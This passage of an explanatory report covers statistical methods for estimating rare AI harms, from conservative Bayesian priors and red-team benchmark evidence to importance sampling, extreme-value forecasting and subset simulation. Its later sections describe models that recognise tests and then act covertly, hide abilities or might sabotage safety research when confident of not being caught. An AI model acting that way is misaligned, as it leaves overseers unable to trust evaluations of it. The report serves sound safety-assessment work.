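Near misses are more common than harms, so an assessor can estimate their rate from a much shorter record. Suppose the audit finds 40 conversations, or one in 5,000, in which the assistant recommended a dangerous dose but the user noticed and did not take it. If one such recommendation in 1,000 leads to serious harm, the rate of harm is one in 5 million, or one expected harm next year. If one in 100 does, the expected number is ten.

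The audit gives the first factor but not the second, which depends on how often users catch mistakes. If a better model makes fewer errors, users may stop checking its advice, so each error becomes more likely to cause harm even as near misses become rarer. The count also covers only one route to harm, so counting wrong doses does not show whether the assistant overlooks the symptoms of a stroke.

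A well-known count of this kind for self-driving cars is the number of "disengagements", in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues accept that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is useful for planning, but argue that it is unsuitable for safety claims. The number depends partly on how readily drivers intervene.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can rarely defend every detail of a prior. In the early 1990s, experts reviewing the protection software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. At one stage they seemed to reason that, because they were reasonably confident of that figure, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out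 when this reasoning is valid.

If the assessor states only that the failure rate is at most y with confidence 1 − x, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and the remaining x on certain failure. The average failure rate is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For this to be no more than 1 in 1,000, the assessor must be 99.91 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The experts' reasonable confidence would not have been nearly enough.

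A clean record greatly lowers the worst-case average failure rate, because a system that always fails would have failed the first test. After such a record, the worst prior places the doubt x at a rate high enough to be dangerous but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed every test. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99 percent confident that the rate is at most 0.0005. The worst-case average is 0.0105 before any tests, 0.00057 after 50 tests without failure and 0.000504 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.0005, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

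The same calculation applies to the assessor who was 90 percent confident that the health assistant's rate was at most 1 in 10 million. Before the audit, the worst-case average is about one harm in ten conversations. After 200,000 clean conversations, it falls to about 3 in 10 million, or 1.5 expected harms next year. The worst-case prior puts the remaining 10 percent probability on a rate of roughly 1 in 190,000, at which the assistant would still have had a 35 percent chance of a clean audit.

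That prior is the worst case only for the average rate. The earlier prior, which placed the doubt just above 1 in a million, would give a forecast of 0.9 harms next year instead of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question gives overly optimistic results.

Their best-known comparison concerns fatal crashes. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million. The RAND figure is based on a classical confidence level and the other two on degrees of belief,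 but the gap between 69 and 476 million comes entirely from the starting belief.

Zhao and colleagues also consider an update to a car that has already driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The new version can need far more miles than the old one did because the assessor's 90 percent belief in the ambitious target was about the old version, and it supports the new one only to the extent that the assessor trusts the new one to be no worse.

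*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives a similar result for a car that stays the same while the season changes. If we are 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving helps less and less.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) measures how much more testing a cautious prior requires. Under a uniform prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure to support a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and used the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending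 on where they drew the boundaries. The lower requirement under the uniform prior therefore came mostly from details of that prior that an assessor would seldom have evidence for.

### Reporting a range

With imprecise probability, the assessor chooses a set of priors, updates each one by Bayes' theorem and reports both the lowest and highest results, rather than only the worst as in conservative Bayesian inference. For the three priors in the health-assistant example, the assessor would report "18 to 96 percent". The standard treatment of imprecise probability is a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley.

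Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the method with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. The prior Beta(2, 2) gives an estimated chance of heads of 0.36. If each of the prior's two numbers can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. They print a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most lopsided priors. More flips would narrow the range.

One reason to report a range is that thin evidence cannot justify choosing one prior over similar ones, and a single number hides this. A company and its critic may also be able to agree on a range when neither would accept the other's prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* stresses that the two endpoints leave out information contained in the full set of probabilities. It helps to list the priors and say which one gives each endpoint.

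Someone still has to decide which priors belong in the set. If it includes every beta distribution, the range for the health assistant runs from almost 0 to almost 100 percent, even after a billion clean conversations, because for any record, some prior is strong enough to outweigh it. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that it does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. Limiting the strength of the priors, as in the coin example, is one way to avoid it, but the limits need a justification too.

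A more practical objection is that a wide range may not help anyone make a decision. If a hospital will use the assistant only when the chance of a harm next year is below 50 percent, it can't decide from a range of 18 to 96 percent. Someone with this range could also reasonably refuse a bet that wins $15 if a harm occurs and loses $10 if it doesn't, and refuse a second bet that wins $15 if no harm occurs and loses $10 if one does, even though taking both would earn $5 for certain.

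The hospital could decide by the worst end of the range, and Salako and Muhammad note that the conservative method amounts to a rule of this kind. It would then reject the assistant. But under this rule the most pessimistic prior in the set determines the decision, so the hospital would have to justify including that prior. Sometimes the hospital can postpone the decision, add a safeguard or pay for a longer audit, and a wide range is a good reason to do so. If it must decide now, it needs either a rule for choosing within the range or a better reason for narrowing it.

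### When the argument itself may be wrong

The methods so far assume that the assessor has reasoned correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety analysis supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a developer argues that an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious harm this year. A reviewer sees a 1 percent chance that the argument fails, and a 5 percent chance of the harm if it does. The total is

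0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000099 + 0.0005 = 0.000599,

or about 6 in 10,000. More than four-fifths of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A developer who raises a verbal risk grade because of doubts about its own analysis is making the same adjustment without numbers.

The correction matters most for very small probabilities. If the developer had argued for a 10 percent risk, the same two inputs would have changed it to 9.95 percent. For a claimed risk of one in a billion, Ord and colleagues assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, which raises the risk to just over one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. In a more extreme case described in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider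 would cause a black-hole disaster, but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a number.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A safety case for an AI agent could have correct calculations and still be wrong in its theory or model. The theory might be that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the model might be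 a list of the steps that lead to harm.

A safety study of another particle accelerator used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of a disaster from one hypothetical form of matter below 2 in a billion. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. After the accelerator had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The study had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. The researchers' corrected estimate was lower than the original. An argument can therefore be flawed without its conclusion being too optimistic, which is why P(X | not A) is usually far below 1.

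*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies almost the same formula to aircraft and other critical systems. If an assessor is 99 percent sure of a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, and the rate is at worst 1 in 1,000 if the claim is false, then the worst-case average is about 1 in 100,000. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change this figure. More confidence in the claim would lower the average, and so would a safeguard that limits the damage if the claim is false.

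Safe operation also reduces the doubt, at a rate that depends on how the system would behave if the claim were false. In one of their examples, an assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. After 1,000 demands without an accident, the worst-case average failure rate falls to about 1 in 10,000. For the AI agent, a year without serious harm is much weaker evidence, because such a year was 95 percent likely even if the argument was wrong. It lowers the chance that the argument is wrong only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent.

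### Are the new inputs only guesses?

The reviewer's 1 percent and 5 percent are guesses, and the table below shows how much the result depends on them. Each entry is the yearly chance of harm, in parts per 10,000, when the developer's argument gives 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the argument fails | 0.5% risk if it fails | 5% risk if it fails | 50% risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.5 | 6 |
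| 1% | 1.5 | 6 | 51 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 51 | 501 |

The results differ by a factor of nearly 500, so nobody should present "6 in 10,000" as a measurement. But reporting the developer's figure unchanged also relies on a guess, that the chance the argument fails multiplied by the risk if it does is close to zero. If that risk is 5 percent, the chance that the argument fails would have to be below 0.2 percent to keep the total under 2 in 10,000.

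Some figures indicate how often arguments fail, though none comes from AI safety cases. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes the costly analyses used to authorize critical systems as "so often wrong", and the 2024 paper calls on companies and regulators to study how often such claims have failed and how badly. Similar data on AI would make estimates of P(not A) less dependent on guesswork.

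The other input, P(X | not A), is roughly the probability the assessor would assign to X without the argument, so it can come from the same sources as a prior. If comparable agents caused the harm in one system-year out of 20, 5 percent is a reasonable starting value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable in risk management when someone has to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice. That seems right, provided the report shows the inputs and how changing them affects the result.

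Ord and colleagues also reply to the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. In general it could, but when the argued figure is 1 in 10,000, nearly any other plausible figure is higher. They accept that their own argument may be flawed too. Even with a 90 percent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the probability in their one-in-a-billion example would rise to about one in 10 million.

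A second argument can reduce the doubt if it does not depend on the first. For example, a developer might show separately that the agent does not attempt the harm and that the surrounding controls would block any attempt. If each argument has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, both fail with probability 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 6 to just over 1 in 10,000. But the two arguments may share an assumption, for example that the agent behaves the same way when it recognizes a test. If that assumption has a 0.5 percent chance of being false, and both arguments fail when it is, the total risk rises to about 3.5 in 10,000.

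### Cromwell's rule

Some safety arguments conclude that a harm is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero. P(X) can still be above zero, because the argument may be wrong. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the principle that nobody should assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. He took the name from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

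This is because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the chance of the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose one auditor considers it impossible that the health assistant has a defect that harms one user in 1,000, and another gives it a probability of one in a million. Both think the rate is 1 in 10 million if there is no such defect. If two of the first hundred users suffer serious harm, the second auditor becomes about 99 percent sure of the defect, while the first must put the harms down to an extraordinary coincidence.

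The rule excludes a probability of zero but does not specify how small a probability may be. Critics worry that if every disaster has some probability, a sufficiently terrible one could justify banning anything. Ord and colleagues respond with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how this could destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. An AI agent with access to a hospital's prescriptions is different, because anyone can describe how it might kill a patient. Its developer needs evidence that the probability of such harm is low as well as evidence that it is not zero.

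## What testing before release can show about rare behaviour

Before release, a system has no record of real use, so the developer has to rely on tests. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model do something harmful. Some red-team tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts. Often, none of several hundred prompts produces a harmful answer.

### How much a clean test is worth

The rule of three turns a clean test into an upper limit on the rate of harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* asks how far such a test should move someone who is undecided between two rates. Under one hypothesis, the model gives harmful output at a rate p. Under the other, the rate is half as high, which is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the test result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate.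 For n independent prompts with no harmful output, it is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

If exactly one prompt produces harmful output, the ratio is about twice as large, because each prompt is twice as likely to produce harmful output at the higher rate.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose a system's rate of harmful outputs is either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent. A test with no harmful outputs is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, and a test with exactly one is 1.54 times as likely. Someone who began with a 50 percent belief in the higher rate would end at 44 percent after the first result or 61 percent after the second. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

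| Rates compared | Belief in the higher rate after a clean test | Belief in the higher rate after one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

The strength of each result is the size of the logarithm of its ratio, whichever hypothesis it favors. This is about np/2 for a clean test and ln 2 − np/2 for one harmful output, as long as that difference is positive. The two are equal at the crossing rate,

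p ≈ ln 2 / n.

Below the crossing rate, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean test. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts: it is 0.13 percent for 520 prompts and about 7 in a million for 100,000. As p falls further below the crossing rate, the evidence from a clean test approaches zero, while one harmful output still nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

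Above the crossing rate, a clean test is stronger evidence than one harmful output. The paper uses this to defend benchmarks, noting that at a rate of 1 percent the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is easy to misread, because at that rate both results favor the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1 percent rate would give about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is reassuring. A single harmful output counts against the model only if p is below 0.27 percent, twice the crossing rate. The range in which a clean test outweighs a result that counts against the model is therefore only 0.13 to 0.27 percent.

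Benchmarks of ordinary size are nearly useless for assessing rare failures, though they are useful for common ones. To shift the odds tenfold towards the safer hypothesis, a clean test needs 458 prompts if p is 1 percent, 4,602 if it is 0.1 percent, and 460,514 if it is 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10 million, a rate mentioned for the health assistant, it needs about 46 million. The shift required depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than a needless delay needs a hundredfold shift, which takes twice as many prompts as a tenfold shift.

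A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Suppose an expert red-team campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. The same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 0.1 percent. If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence. A published attack success rate doesn't show which of these cases applies. A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert makes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. Developers could estimate how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models by running it on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but almost none report doing so.

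For ordinary prompts, the measured rate of harm also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not say how many of those responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate of harm per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

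### The same question asked ten thousand times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely many times before giving a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

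Estimating the rate of a very rare answer by counting takes many runs. To estimate a rate p to within about 10 percent, a tester needs to see the answer about 100 times, which takes about 100/p runs. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is ten million runs. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods that engineers and physicists use to estimate the probability of rare events with far fewer samples.

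### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws samples from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a question, the tester

1. makes a modified copy of the model that gives such answers more often;
2. samples answers from the copy and marks the harmful ones;
3. gives each harmful answer x a weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the copy;
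4. adds up the weights and divides by the number of samples.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the copy once in a hundred, and every harmful answer is 10,000 times more likely from the copy. Among 10,000 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the number of answers gives one in a million. Counting harmful answers from the original model would take 100 million samples to reach the same accuracy.

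The method can fail badly if the copy makes only some kinds of harmful answer more common. Suppose the harm takes two equally likely forms, and the copy almost never produces the second. A sample of 10,000 will probably contain none of that form, so the estimate will be half the true rate, and you could not detect the error from the sample. The rare samples that do contain the second form will give it an enormous weight, which makes the estimate far too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a typical one is too low.

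Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on tiny models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's most likely next token when the input was random. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they knew from running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

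"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which does not need to find an input that makes the model produce the target token. Just before choosing a token, a model computes a list of internal numbers called activations. The main version of activation extrapolation records these lists for many inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded lists give about 4.3 billion artificial lists. The estimated probability is the share of artificial lists that would produce the target token.

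Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain counting. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in activation extrapolation because some triggering inputs are practically impossible to find. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function, a kind of scrambling program, produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

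The comparison made both methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a score that handles zeros without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high, because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent, which they need not be.

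Later work estimates probabilities for whole answers rather than single tokens. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, and their estimates from 1,000 samples per question generally agreed with counts from 10,000. They report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also estimated one probability at 5 in a trillion, which is far too small to check by counting 10,000 answers.

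Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked their estimates at much lower probabilities. They used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, and more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They chose events whose probabilities could be established independently. One group concerned whether particular tokens appear in the output. For events in this group rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, including the computation used to train the modified copy.

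In tests on GPT-2 with 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of repeated estimates of such rare events were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, an estimate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. Such an estimate is imprecise, but it is still far more informative than a benchmark result with no failures. Nobody has shown that estimates are this accurate for harmful actions by a large agent, where the true rate is unknown.

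### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling estimates the risk from one query or from a specified distribution of queries. A released model may receive billions of queries, and a few of them may account for most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how dangerous the worst of these queries will be.

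Jones and colleagues first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behavior. Even when a test produces no bad answers, some queries have much higher probabilities than others. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the score of the riskiest query grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

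Suppose the line gives a highest elicitation probability of 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 100,000 among 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability shrinks by a sixth, from −6 to −5, and then by a sixth of what remains with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is about 1 in 15,000 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 3,000 for 100,000. Small errors in the test become larger errors in the forecast. If the first figure had been 1 in 2 million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 1,400, about twice as high.

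The chance of seeing the behavior at least once differs from the highest probability. It comes from the earlier formula for repeated use, with a separate elicitation probability for each query. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance by drawing the elicitation probabilities from the test results and, for the riskiest queries, from the fitted line.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both in its main experiment, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, it forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit harmful information in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell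 curve to the scores of all the sampled queries. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have included some very large errors. The paper's method underestimated the probability in 34 percent of forecasts, and the simpler method did so in 72 percent.

Forecasts based on 1,000 test queries were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 20, when they estimated the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 queries. With an error of that size, a forecast of 1 percent could correspond to a true chance of 20 percent or 0.05 percent.

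To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, or of a keyword within it, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked for a keyword anywhere in them. Its forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The team also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under many different instructions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but such choices may not predict what an agent does in open-ended work.

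Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six. They expect the straight-line trend to continue. It may, but the ten riskiest queries in a small test may not include the kind of query that accounts for most of the risk among a billion.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, long used to study the failure of buildings and other structures, splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly narrow conditions, ending in the failure F_L, then

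P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_(L−1)).

A tester can estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. The tester draws random cases, scores how close each is to failure, and keeps the closest tenth, which sets a cut-off. Small random changes to these cases produce a new set that all meet the cut-off. The tester keeps the closest tenth of the new set, and repeats until the cut-off reaches the failure itself. If this takes five steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the estimated probability of failure is 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 cases per step, this takes about 100,000 runs instead of ten million.

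The method multiplies the five probabilities together, so their errors multiply too. If each probability is 20 percent too high, the result is about two and a half times the true value. The method also needs a score that reflects how close a case is to failure. Otherwise, it can discard a case early because it looks safe, even though one small change would make it fail.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, replace the engineer's hand-made score with one learned from examples of failures and normal cases. They first tested the method on a program that reads handwritten digits, using a million slightly altered versions of each of 100 images to find the true error rate. The true rate averaged 0.403 percent. The new method estimated 0.402 to 0.403 percent, and the traditional method estimated 0.96 percent. This is a strong result, but errors that occur about once in 250 cases are not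 very rare.

Wang and colleagues then estimated how often attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeed, using 40,320 records of attempted attacks and harmless requests. Their best score gave estimates that differed from the reference rates by 2.6 percent on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28 percent either way, so the experiment cannot show that the method is accurate to within 3 percent. Between 5 and 25 percent of the attacks succeeded at each turn, and the final rates were low only because the researchers multiplied this by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. The method therefore did not have to find behaviour that the model itself rarely shows.

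The learned score marks a region where failures are common, so the team has to correct the result for harmless cases inside the region and failures outside it. When the team applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error was about 42 percent. A new correction reduced the error to 2.9 percent but required labeled examples from the new style, and no such examples exist for a harm that nobody has seen.

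Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a 95 percent chance that their estimate is no more than 20 times too high. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate may be too low, which is the error that matters most for safety.

Parulekar and Liu tried a similar chain of steps on the tiny models and truly rare tokens of the earlier benchmark, working with activations instead of text. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the two-layer one. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation scored best because it tended to overestimate. An assessor should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate would be before choosing a method.

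### Test queries and real queries

All of these methods estimate a rate for the queries or situations that the tester supplied. If real users ask different things, the estimate may be a poor guide to the rate after release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so this difference does not show that the benchmarks are bad tests of deliberate misuse. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

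Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguard. For one request to the Phi-4 model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the riskiest rephrasing. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the topic as a whole.

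Predictions for the whole collection were more successful. Estimates for 30 percent of the 7,725 rephrased queries predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent well, but both groups were random parts of the same collection. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

A rare kind of query can account for most of a model's harmful answers. Suppose a test covers ordinary questions and correctly estimates that the model answers 1 in 10 million of them harmfully. If 1 in 10,000 real queries is of a kind the test left out, and the model answers 1 percent of those harmfully, they add one harmful answer per million queries overall. The true rate is then eleven times the estimate. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing test queries from earlier use or a small trial release,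 but users find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers change their methods.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This can bias a result in either direction, because the model may behave well when it is being watched or behave badly if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also hide an ability by performing worse than it could.

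Some experimental evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work by the safety organization Apollo Research, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages about being tested, and less often when they inserted such passages. The edits did not explain all of the behavior, and the speaker was unsure why.

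*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and answered questions about where each came from. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

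These scores measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked, but the model may not consider the question otherwise. The scores also depend on the method. A fixed set of questions can understate a model's ability, and which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the judgments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six models and found that a simple classifier could use them to separate test prompts from real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

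More realistic tests help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated coding environment that the UK AI Security Institute built to closely imitate a real product. When the simulation used tasks from the institute's own coding work, models could hardly tell it from real use. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time when choosing between two transcripts. But the models still picked out scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research, because the tasks were suspicious. The Opus preview mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases when it did not reason in writing and 17.1 percent when it did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent.

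If the task itself makes a model suspect it is being tested, the results are less distorted when the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use, because the model would then behave the same way in both. This may not last, because a model that often receives such tasks in real use will have less reason to think they are tests.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They add that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that it will not be caught. More trials of the same kind would not remove this doubt.

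If a model behaves safely whenever it recognizes a test, the tests it recognizes provide no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. If it recognizes 90 percent of 520 prompts, only 52 prompts count towards a clean result, and the upper limit on its rate of harmful output rises from about 0.6 to 6 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the test sets no upper limit. Importance sampling and the other methods do not solve this problem, because they would then improve the estimate of how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. Running the test on a model already known to misbehave would show how sensitive the test is, but would overstate its sensitivity for a new model that is better at recognizing it.

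### From a bad answer to a harm

These estimates usually rely on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and the judge's errors matter most when real cases are rare. Suppose one answer in a million is truly harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Out of a million answers, it will flag about 101, only one of them harmful. The estimated rate will be about a hundred times too high, however good the sampling is. In a study by Souly and colleagues, an AI grader flagged some transcripts for sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. A judge can also miss harmful answers, especially if a capable model disguises them.

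Even a correct count of harmful answers doesn't give the rate of harm, because that rate also depends on what users do with the advice, as with the health assistant's near misses. No test of the model can measure what users do. An agent that can delete a company's database can cause harm without a user acting on its output, but the chance of harm still depends on whether the company has a backup or requires approval for the command.

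## What the records of systems in use show

Unlike test results, the record of a system in use also reflects what users and bystanders do. It usually includes many minor harms and few or none of the worst. The best records are for driverless cars, because companies log every mile and US regulators require them to report crashes. The records for chatbots and software agents contain less information and are harder to interpret.

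### How many miles without a death

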